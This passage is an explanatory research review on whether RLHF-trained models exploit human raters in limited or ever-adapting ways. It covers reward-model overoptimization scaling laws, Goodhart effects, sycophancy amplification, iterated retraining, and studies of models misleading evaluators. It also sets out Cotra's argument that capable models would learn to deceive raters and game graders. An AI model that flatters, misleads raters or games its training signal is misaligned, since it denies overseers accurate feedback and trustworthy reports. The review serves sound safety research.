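# Testing whether AI models exploit human raters in bounded or adaptive ways

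## Two hypotheses about how trained models exploit human raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a language model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they approved. Developers commonly use RLHF to train AI assistants, and they use it for tasks that a program can't easily grade, such as summarizing a document or answering an open-ended question.

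A rater (a person whose judgments developers use to train or select a model) may approve a wrong answer because it sounds confident or repeats the rater's own opinion, and training then makes such answers more common. One hypothesis is that a trained model exploits a limited set of weaknesses in its raters, which developers can find and repair. The other is that the model keeps exploiting new ones as training gets stronger or as developers repair the old ones. Developers who accept the first hypothesis will pay for better labels and wait for the problem to shrink, while those who accept the second will treat every repair as temporary and look for a training signal that depends less on unaided human judgment.

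### From a judgment to a training signal

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. Raters, often crowd-workers, see several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The fitting usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

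P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

When the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that raters prefer A is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent when A leads by one point and about 88 percent when A leads by two. Fitting adjusts the network until these probabilities match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score any number of answers without a person having to read them.

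The policy (the model in training) now produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines the objective as expected reward minus a penalty of (1/β) times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further in pursuit of reward. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one.

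Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to use the same reward model. It leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand. KL divergence, training steps and n all measure optimization strength, meaning how hard the policy has been pushed toward the training signal, but they do not convert into one another. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both while answers are improving and after further optimization starts to make them worse.

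Human labels are expensive, so many experiments do without them. Gao and colleagues use a large reward model to supply the labels instead. Others use a judge model, a language model that grades outputs directly. Either substitute makes large experiments affordable, but the weaknesses a policy finds in it are those of a network, and concluding that human raters share them requires a further argument.

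### Reward-model error and rater error

The reward model can mispredict what raters would prefer, and the raters can misjudge which answer is better. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 9*. The distinction matters because spending more money affects the two errors differently.

Reward-model error shrinks with data. Gao and colleagues found that with more comparisons, true quality after optimization was higher and fell less far short of the reward model's score. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely improved on chance. But the experiment had no rater error, because the labels came from a network that always marked the answer it scored higher as better, and the experimenters defined that network's score as the truth.

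Some rater error is carelessness that varies from day to day, and it averages out as labels accumulate, but a tendency that raters share remains. If most raters favor the answer that agrees with the user, collecting more labels from the same people will only give a more precise estimate of that bias.

Shapira and colleagues worked out what follows for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. They assume reward-model error away: the developers know the raters' choice probabilities exactly, and the reward model is flexible enough to fit them as well as any score can. The raters' bias still passes into the reward, and optimization multiplies it. Take some illustrative numbers. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60 percent of the time, and nothing else affects the score. The reward model then puts agreement ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41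 points, ahead, and by the e^(βr) rule the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 1.5^β. A policy that endorsed false beliefs in 20 percent of its answers before training endorses them in 27 percent at β = 1, 65 percent at β = 5 and 94 percent at β = 10. The reward model made no mistake anywhere in this, and a mild lean in the raters has still become a near-constant habit in the policy. (The result needs some care. Raters who favour agreement in most comparisons but reject it overwhelmingly in a few can produce a reward that points the other way.)

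Real raters do seem to favor answers that match the user's views. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset released by Anthropic, had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which answer the human had chosen. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features. In a separate comparison, people tended to prefer truthful corrections to well-written sycophantic answers, but sometimes chose the sycophantic ones. Users in trials also preferred the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

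Much of the engineering literature focuses on the reward model. Lambert, citing a 2023 talk by John Schulman, lists three sources of error: the reward model cannot fit preferences perfectly, it overfits its sample, and training optimizes the policy too strongly against it. A developer could eliminate all three and still have a policy optimized for the raters' mistakes.

To detect those mistakes, an experimenter needs a gold evaluation, which is a better measure of quality than the training signal and is kept out of training. It might use untimed experts or known answers. Overoptimization is training past the point where gold quality starts to fall while the score on the training signal, the proxy, still rises. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does worse on fresh examples by the same measure. An overoptimized model's proxy score keeps rising even on fresh examples.

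### Bounded and adaptive exploitation

An exploit is a recurring output pattern that raises the rating without raising gold quality. Padding and unearned confidence are possible exploits. A single bad answer that happened to score well doesn't count because it isn't a recurring pattern. A repair is a change to the training signal that aims to remove a known exploit, such as new labels, a penalty, or a retrained reward model.

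Exploitation is *bounded* if the policy uses a limited set of exploits, so that new ones become rare and repairs last. It is *adaptive* if the policy keeps producing new exploits as optimization strength grows or as repairs remove old ones. These are working definitions, and few studies use either term. They leave some room for disagreement about what counts as a new exploit. For example, a policy that agrees with a conservative and then with a liberal writes two opposite texts by following one rule, and the rater bias that Shapira and colleagues describe can favour both. Counting these as two exploits would make almost any policy look adaptive. An existing exploit can also become more frequent without new ones appearing, as in the worked example above, where sycophancy rose from a fifth of answers to nearly all of them.

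Adaptation can happen during training or at run time. In training-time adaptation, developers run more steps or penalize an old pattern, and the optimization algorithm shifts the policy toward another pattern that now scores well. The policy doesn't need to represent the raters for this to happen. In run-time adaptation, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the prompt and its general knowledge to work out what a particular rater will miss, then writes its answer accordingly. Evidence about one kind of adaptation is of little use for judging the other. For example, a lab might deal with every exploit that appears in its training runs and still face a model that invents a new one for an unfamiliar rater.

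### Why a growing gap proves little

Noise alone can produce a widening gap between score and quality, so such a gap doesn't by itself show exploitation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a measure fails under optimization into four categories. The most basic is the regressional Goodhart effect, in which selecting on a noisy score also selects favourable noise.

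Gao and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let the score be true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so each extra unit of score adds half a unit of expected quality. If both averages are zero, an answer scoring 2 has an expected quality of 1, and an answer scoring 10 has an expected quality of 5. The gap between score and expected quality has grown from 1 to 5, and it grows without limit as the score rises. Yet no exploitation has occurred, and choosing the top-scoring answer is always the right decision because expected quality rises with score. A reply to an early version of the taxonomy, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that this case may not be a Goodhart effect at all, because the statistical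 relation between proxy and goal continues to hold.

Falling quality is better evidence, because it cannot happen under the assumptions above. When Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, they concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or another effect was at work. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of quality and error and finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, then among the highest scores, quality falls as the score rises, roughly because an enormous score most likely comes from one enormous error. Random error can therefore make quality fall without any pattern that could be called an exploit.

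Another of the four categories is the extremal effect, in which optimization moves outputs out of the range where the score had tracked quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A reward model fitted to ordinary answers has to extrapolate once the policy writes extraordinary ones. (The causal effect, in which someone intervenes on the measure and so cuts its link to the goal, matters less here.)

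The dispute about raters is mostly about the adversarial Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant define it by the presence of an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. A policy in training may not have anything that counts as a goal, so for raters it is more useful to define the effect loosely, as the shortfall that arises because the optimizer produces outputs that target the score's errors. This is close to one of Manheim and Garrabrant's subcategories, the cobra effect, in which the party in charge uses an incentive to tie an agent's goal to the metric, and the agent then raises the metric in a way nobody had considered. Reward in RLHF is an incentive of that kind.

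Bounded and adaptive exploitation are both adversarial in this looser sense, so evidence against pure noise does not by itself favour either hypothesis. Three measurements could distinguish between them, because the hypotheses predict different results for each.

| Measurement | Bounded exploitation predicts | Adaptive exploitation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold quality against optimization strength | Any fall levels off once the policy uses its few exploits to the full; after repairs it does not return | Quality keeps falling as strength grows, and falls again after each repair |
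| Discovery curve: cumulative number of distinct exploits found, against optimization strength or search effort | Flattens | Keeps climbing |
| Cost of finding each new exploit after repairs | Rises from one round of repair to the next | Stays level or falls |

The quality curve is the easiest to obtain and the least informative. A single exploit with no natural ceiling, such as length, could lower quality for as long as training continues, which would make the exploitation look adaptive. The discovery curve measures the right thing directly, but it is hard to decide which exploits count as distinct. The effort needed to find an exploit after each repair bears most closely on whether repairs last, provided the searchers are equally skilled and persistent in every round. If they tire or learn the system, the effort changes for reasons unrelated to how many exploits remain.

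### The two positions

The case for bounded exploitation starts from the premise that human feedback fails to discourage bad output mainly when raters cannot tell that it is bad. When raters can recognise a fault, developers can correct it by warning them about it, showing them a few examples, and training the model on prompts that tend to provoke it. Crude sycophancy seems to be this kind of fault, since most people can spot it once someone has pointed it out.

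There is some evidence for the bounded view. Lambert recalls the complaint in 2023 that RLHF made models refuse harmless requests. Llama 2 Chat, for example, refused to explain how to kill a Linux process because it said it could not help harm a living being. Lambert blames an overcautious period in the industry more than RLHF itself, and notes that the complaint faded very quickly. However, he does not fully hold the bounded view. In the same lecture, he says that optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it, and he sees the same pattern in newer models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

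The fullest statement of the adaptive position is Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company that trains one model on human feedback across many tasks until it can do scientific research by itself. A model that capable, she argues, would understand its own training, including the psychology of the people who rate it. Those people make systematic errors, so a misleading answer will sometimes earn more reward than an honest one. In those cases, training toward maximum reward pushes the model to give the misleading answer.

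Cotra then considers fixes a developer might try, including more thoughtful raters, requiring the model to explain its choices, adversarial training on situations built to tempt it, and correcting the reward when someone later discovers bad behaviour. In her view, none of these removes the incentive to deceive. They "change the nature of the game". With better raters, for example, the model is rewarded for whatever misleads those better raters. Honesty can score as well as deception only if no situation remains in which the model could tell that deception would earn more reward. If a few such situations remain, the highest-scoring strategy is to behave well while watching for them, which is effectively run-time adaptation.

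Even the more modest repairs have this weakness on a small scale. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty needs an automatic detector of agreement, which adds another proxy to the chain. They warn that any practical detector is noisy and that optimizing against it risks exploiting its systematic errors. They do not test the penalty, so whether a policy would exploit those errors remains an empirical question.

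There are good reasons not to apply Cotra's argument directly to existing models. She wrote about a hypothetical system far beyond those of 2022, deliberately assumed that its developers take only basic precautions, and says she is not confident even in this conditional claim. By "incentivized" she means only that the behaviour would earn more reward, and she treats whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question. She believes it would, but some people she has spoken to think honesty is an especially simple or natural strategy, which training would tend to settle on even if it earned somewhat less reward. Cotra finds their arguments unpersuasive, partly because they require training to be powerful enough to produce a transformative model, yet weak in the particular way that would keep the model honest.

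The two positions overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Cotra expects ordinary repairs to remove the great majority of everyday faults, and the bounded argument, stated carefully, covers only faults that raters can recognise. The positions differ on how many faults raters would still miss after being warned and given time to look, and on whether training leads a policy to those faults.

The most natural evidence does not distinguish between the two hypotheses. Cotra reports that many researchers in academia and industry expect the current process of training out bad behaviour to keep working, and that they and their opponents cite the same incidents, one side as reassurance and the other as warning. Suppose researchers train out the unintended behaviours they find, and find fewer over the years. The bounded view predicts this, and so does Cotra's, because a model that anticipates its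 tests would also stop failing them. A flattening discovery curve is therefore compatible with either view if the raters do the counting. If the curve flattens under a gold evaluation, that favours bounded exploitation, at least for the exploits the evaluation can detect.

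## Simulated raters: true quality measured as optimization increases

In most published curves of gold quality against optimization strength, a neural network replaces the human rater. The design grew out of an experiment in which people did the rating. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each to a different optimization strength, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the raters' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated.

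Length may have been part of the problem. In a separate test, people made small edits to improve summaries, and the team checked how often an evaluator picked the improved version. When the edits also shortened the summary, human evaluators picked it 76.4 percent of the time and the largest reward model only 62.6 percent. The reward model had learned to overvalue length more than the raters did, and a policy could exploit that difference without fooling any person.

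We can learn little about human weaknesses from this curve because human raters supplied both the training labels and the grades. A blind spot they shared would have raised the reward and the grade together. Stiennon and colleagues compared the raters' judgments with their own and found that raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. This suggests that the raters were not careless and did not misread the instructions, but both groups made the same kind of comparison and could still have missed the same faults.

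The experiment also required thousands of hours of rating for the training set alone. Fitting a formula to the curve requires precise measurements at many points, and each measurement takes many new comparisons.

### A large reward model in place of the rater

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their simulated rater. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for its InstructGPT models. This gold model, whose score they treated as true quality, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model at every stage. Gold scores are in standard deviations, with zero at the starting policy's average.

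They plotted gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its root is a more natural measure of how far the policy has traveled. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold score, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are coefficients fitted to each experiment. This β is different from the one that set the strength of the KL penalty in the previous section. In both formulas, α produces the early improvement, and the β term grows with distance until it outweighs that improvement.

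The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks when log d = α/β − 1. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, this peak is near d = 10.3 (a KL divergence of about 106), where the gold score is βd, or about 3.1. After that, the policy gets worse while the proxy score continues to rise. By d = 28 (a KL divergence of about 786), the policy is only as good as it was before training, and the formula puts no lower limit on how much worse it can get.

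Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying out different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which grows roughly in proportion to d.

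### What the coefficients measure

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using the categories of Goodhart effect from the previous section. Because the proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, they read the difference between its slope and α as the regressional effect, the part of the apparent gain that was only favorable noise. They attribute β mostly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy would then write answers far longer than any in the comparisons, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies gave very long answers when short ones would have been better.

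Larger reward models had smaller values of β. In reinforcement learning, this decline was smooth and roughly logarithmic in the parameter count, while a single α fitted every size of reward model. Small changes in β have large effects. If β falls from 0.3 to 0.25 in the example above, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 106 to about 403, and the best gold score rises from 3.1 to 5.0. Extra comparisons helped only if they were new. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one, but a single pass over four times as much data helped substantially.

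Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was nearly identical. If more capable policies were better at finding errors, the larger one should have overoptimized sooner, so this result is mild evidence against the idea that exploitation automatically worsens with capability. But it rests on two sizes, both small by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating. They considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expect that the fitted laws may break down for models that can.

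The standard defense against overoptimization is the KL penalty, and here it did disappointingly little. Across penalties of different strengths, the gold score depended only on how much KL divergence the policy had used. A stronger penalty halted the policy earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the training run early would have done. It did raise the *proxy* score at a given KL divergence, so a developer watching only the proxy would have seen an improvement that didn't exist. (Gao and colleagues add that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.)

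The same curve appears when there is no separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such algorithms on the Reddit summarization task, with three model sizes and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries. Performance rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

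Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence, but a parabola in d fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore establish that there is a hump, but not its exact shape. The formula and the parabola in d diverge quickly beyond the measured range, so extrapolations depend on which one is used.

Rafailov and colleagues also added a length correction to the training objective, because policies trained with DPO are known to exploit length. Quality still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the fall worse. They conclude that length is not the only thing policies can exploit. This is one of the few results from quality curves that bears on the number of exploits, and it gives only a lower bound, because at least one other source of error remained and nobody identified it. Model size also had some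 effect, opposite to the worry that larger models exploit errors more. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized almost immediately and relied most heavily on length. The largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none under one of the three algorithms.

### Heavy tails and dependent errors

The formulas describe the decline but don't explain it. As before, the proxy score is true quality plus an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that what happens to true quality depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as the error gets larger. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

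An example shows why this matters under a KL penalty. Suppose the chance of an error above x points is 1/x³. One answer in a billion from the starting policy then has an error of more than 1,000 points. If training makes such answers appear once in a thousand, the expected reward rises by at least one point, since a thousandth of 1,000 is 1, and the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If training instead makes errors above a million points appear once in a million answers, the expected reward still rises by at least one point, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. In both cases nearly all the policy's answers are the same as before, so average quality hasn't changed. With heavy-tailed error, a policy can therefore earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no better than it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

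When errors are light-tailed, the policy can't gain much reward from rare, extreme errors while keeping KL divergence small. If the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), making errors above 1,000 points appear once in a thousand answers requires a KL divergence of about 1, and aiming for even larger errors requires no less. The policy then does better by improving its answers across the board. Kwa and colleagues prove that in an idealized setting, where quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes expected quality grow without bound.

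These theorems prove that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty probably would not find them. They are more worried about the common practice of holding KL divergence at a fixed target, which they think would probably leave quality near its starting level if errors were heavy-tailed.

They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which has a light tail. They also searched directly for text that the larger reward model would give an extreme score. The best text they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. It was so improbable that producing it in one answer out of a hundred would require a KL divergence of 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02,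 too little to justify the divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out larger errors.

This leaves a puzzle. If the errors are light-tailed, and independent light-tailed errors can't make quality fall, why did it fall for Gao and colleagues? Kwa and colleagues think that the independence assumption is what fails. Large errors may occur mainly on answers that are bad or mediocre, because the features that inflate the score are ones that people dislike. To see how this could work, imagine that the reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly and makes errors only on middling ones. Selecting for very high scores then mostly selects middling answers with large errors, and quality remains middling however high the score goes. (They do mention other possibilities, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open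 ones did not.)

If the errors are light-tailed, the falling curves are better evidence of exploitation than they first appeared. Random, thick-tailed error would be ruled out as the explanation, leaving errors that occur systematically with particular kinds of answer, which is roughly what an exploit is. But one such kind of answer would be enough to produce the fall, so the argument doesn't favor either the bounded or the adaptive hypothesis.

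### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

If the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a normal distribution, M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the others. A policy can at most choose the best of the answers covered, and the best of N normal draws is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A KL limit of K separately caps the improvement at √(2K) standard deviations. The lower cap determines the result, so a developer should increase K in proportion to log M. A smaller K leaves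 some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization.

The law implies severely diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data ceiling by only about 40 percent.

To test the proposed law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, while √M explained 80 percent and M explained 57 percent. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the proposed √(log M) law. √(log M) fit statistically better than log M only for the two larger proxies.

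They also repeated the experiment with noisy labels. They converted the gold model's preferences into probabilities and used these to draw each label at random, which reversed about a third of the labels. The fit was slightly worse, but the trend was the same. This supports the earlier point that random mistakes by raters average out. The experiment didn't test mistakes that raters share, because they drew every label independently, based on the gold model's true preference.

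Aouad and colleagues' theory explains why true quality would reach a ceiling better than why it would decline. To show that the ceiling is reachable, they use a proxy score that is the best possible estimate of quality given the data, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers expected quality. Real reward models estimate quality less well, especially on answers unlike the ones they trained on. In their experiments, the researchers used only best-of-n and reweighting of a fixed pool of answers. They did not train a policy, and they list policy training and human preferences as the next things to try.

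### Repeated rounds of training

If a reward model fails because the policy's answers have moved away from those the reward model was trained on, the natural repair is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers, retrain the reward model, and continue. Many developers already do this. It is the closest thing in the simulated experiments to the repairs the bounded hypothesis relies on.

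Gao and colleagues derive how much it should help, on two assumptions: α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances traveled in successive rounds add up. Divide a total distance d into k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the total over k rounds is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is therefore βd log k. In the earlier example, with α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10.3, four rounds would add about 4.3 to a gold score of 3.1.

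The formula also implies that with k rounds the peak lies k times as far out and is k times as high, so four rounds would put it near d = 41, with a gold score of about 12. Nobody should take a gain of 12 standard deviations literally, and Gao and colleagues note that the law must fail once the rounds become very short. But for any fixed number of rounds, the formula still implies a peak followed by a decline. If α and β do stay the same, retraining postpones overoptimization but doesn't prevent it, and it doesn't reduce the regressional shortfall, which the α term captures.

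*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether repeating RLHF over several rounds resolves overoptimization, postpones it, or perpetuates it as a cycle that recurs in different forms. This is close to the question of whether exploitation is bounded or adaptive. The experiment trained a policy with 410 million parameters over four rounds, using labels from a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Each configuration ran with eight random seeds, except one that ran with four.

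In their best configuration, each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far, and the policy restarted from its original state every round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, gold scores collapsed past a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below the starting level. By the fourth, they stayed positive even at high KL divergence. But most configurations improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found overoptimization that the averages did not show. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence.

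Restarting the policy mattered. A policy carried over from one round to the next often started the new round damaged, and a better reward model didn't repair it. With full carry-over, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. The researchers attribute this to falling entropy. They say that after prolonged optimization, the policy's answers varied too little for it to learn much from them. Starting each round from a blend of the old and new policies worked better on average, but the worst-affected runs still didn't recover.

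These results don't properly test the βd log k prediction. Wolf and colleagues fitted no values of α or β. The gains did slow down, and log k also grows more slowly with each round, so the results loosely fit the prediction. But Gao and colleagues assumed that distances add up across rounds. That assumption describes a policy that carries over between rounds, which was the configuration that did worst. Where iteration worked well, the policy restarted every round, so the assumption didn't hold.

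Of the three answers that Wolf and colleagues offered, "partly resolves" fits their data best, but their curves can't rule out the third, that overoptimization keeps recurring in different forms. The overoptimization left in round four might come from weaker versions of the round-one exploits, or from new exploits that the policy turned to when the old ones stopped raising its reward. The gold score would look the same in both cases. Distinguishing them would require reading the policy's answers and sorting them by type of exploit, as researchers have done when retraining a reward model on the exploits from a real run.

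*Alignment Tampering* (2026) follows one bias through five rounds, with GPT-4.1 ranking the answers. In the first three rounds, training rapidly amplified the bias toward its maximum, and retraining made almost no difference. Amplification slowed in the fourth round and was mostly gone by the fifth, once the accumulated preference data had become less biased. The policy's answers also improved less than they had in earlier rounds. An experimenter who stopped after three rounds would have concluded that the repair didn't work, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' experiment three rounds gave most of the benefit. So we don't yet know in general how many rounds a repair needs, even when the bias is known and the rater is a network.

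New labels may not always be necessary. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the original comparisons and reweights them partway through training to make the reward model accurate on the kind of answer the policy now writes. In its experiments, this method reached a higher final reward than standard training, which stagnated early. The paper also argues that standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the reward model is fitted to the starting policy's answers. This supports the extremal reading of β, that some of the loss occurs because the reward model is accurate on the starting policy's answers rather than the current policy's, and that the original labels contain enough information to reduce it.

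### What a simulated rater leaves out

The experiment treats the gold model's score as true quality, so it cannot detect the gold model's own mistakes. Suppose the gold model overrates answers with invented citations. It scores those answers higher when labeling the training pairs, so the proxy learns to reward them and the policy produces more of them. The gold score then rises, and the experiment records an improvement. The curves therefore measure only the proxy reward model's error relative to the gold model.

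Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They say it leaves out raters who choose options that only *appear* to match what they want. As an example, they cite a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

| Study | Source of training labels | Source of gold score | Method of optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Human raters | Human raters | Reinforcement learning, best-of-n |
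| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | The same model | Reinforcement learning, best-of-n |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Human raters | GPT-4 as judge model | Direct alignment |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7B reward model | The same model | Reinforcement learning, four rounds |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B reward model | The same model | Best-of-n, reweighting |

Only Rafailov and colleagues used a gold score from a different source than the labels. The decline they found could partly reflect human error that GPT-4 detected, but their design can't separate the effect of that error from a policy's ordinary failure to generalize. GPT-4 also has its own weaknesses as a judge.

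One could defend the simulations by treating the gold model as true quality and the small proxy as the human rater. The curves then describe what happens when a policy optimizes against any evaluator that learned about quality from limited experience, including a person. This is a reasonable argument for expecting *some* decline when a policy optimizes hard enough against human judgment. It doesn't establish where the decline would start, because β depends on the size of a network and its number of training examples, and nobody knows the equivalent for a person. People can also reread an answer, look something up, or heed a warning about a trick they fell for last week, whereas a proxy reward model stays fixed until someone retrains it.

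The simulated rater may also be too easy to imitate. Gao and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 for both the gold model and the proxies, and they warn that reward models tend to be correlated with one another. If the proxies share the gold model's quirks, they will match it more closely than they would match a person, and the resulting curves will be too optimistic.

Some later writing draws stronger conclusions from these curves than they support. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites them as evidence that reward hacking is "a structural instability of proxy-based alignment under scale", driven jointly by wordiness, sycophancy and fabricated reasoning. Gao and colleagues measured none of those three patterns. They found that the gap between proxy and true scores widens as optimization continues against a fixed reward model. But the gap shrank with larger reward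 models and more data, and a larger policy didn't widen it. If "scale" means model size, these results count against the survey's claim. Sycophancy that raters themselves reward also would not have appeared in the gap.

The simulated experiments treat the gold model's preferences as true quality, so they would miss a problem that has occurred with human raters. According to Stiennon and colleagues, raters in an earlier summarization project by Ziegler and colleagues considered the policy's summaries good, while the researchers considered them fairly poor. The raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the policy had learned to copy. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters in detail, answering their questions in a shared chat room, and monitoring how often they agreed with the researchers. Agreement was high in their own summarization project, which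 somewhat supports the view that developers can repair a rater weakness once they have noticed it. The researchers noticed this one because they compared the raters' judgments with their own. If they had used the raters' preferences as the gold score, the copying would have counted as quality.

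## Real raters checked against known correct answers

Some tasks have correct answers that don't depend on what raters prefer. A program passes or fails its tests, and careful readers can agree on the answer to a question about a story. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks to test whether RLHF makes people more likely to approve a model's wrong answers.

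The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each question had two options: the answer that several people had settled on without a time limit, and the most tempting wrong answer. The policy had to choose an option and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems averaging 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

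Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, in two runs. One used a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The other used a task-specific reward model fitted to people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. This rule correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

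The team then sampled 250 questions per task and showed people the answers from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew which model had written an answer or saw the same question twice, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. Their verdicts were never used in training, so if the policy fooled them, it did so with habits it had learned from a substitute for human raters.

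### More approval, about the same number of correct answers

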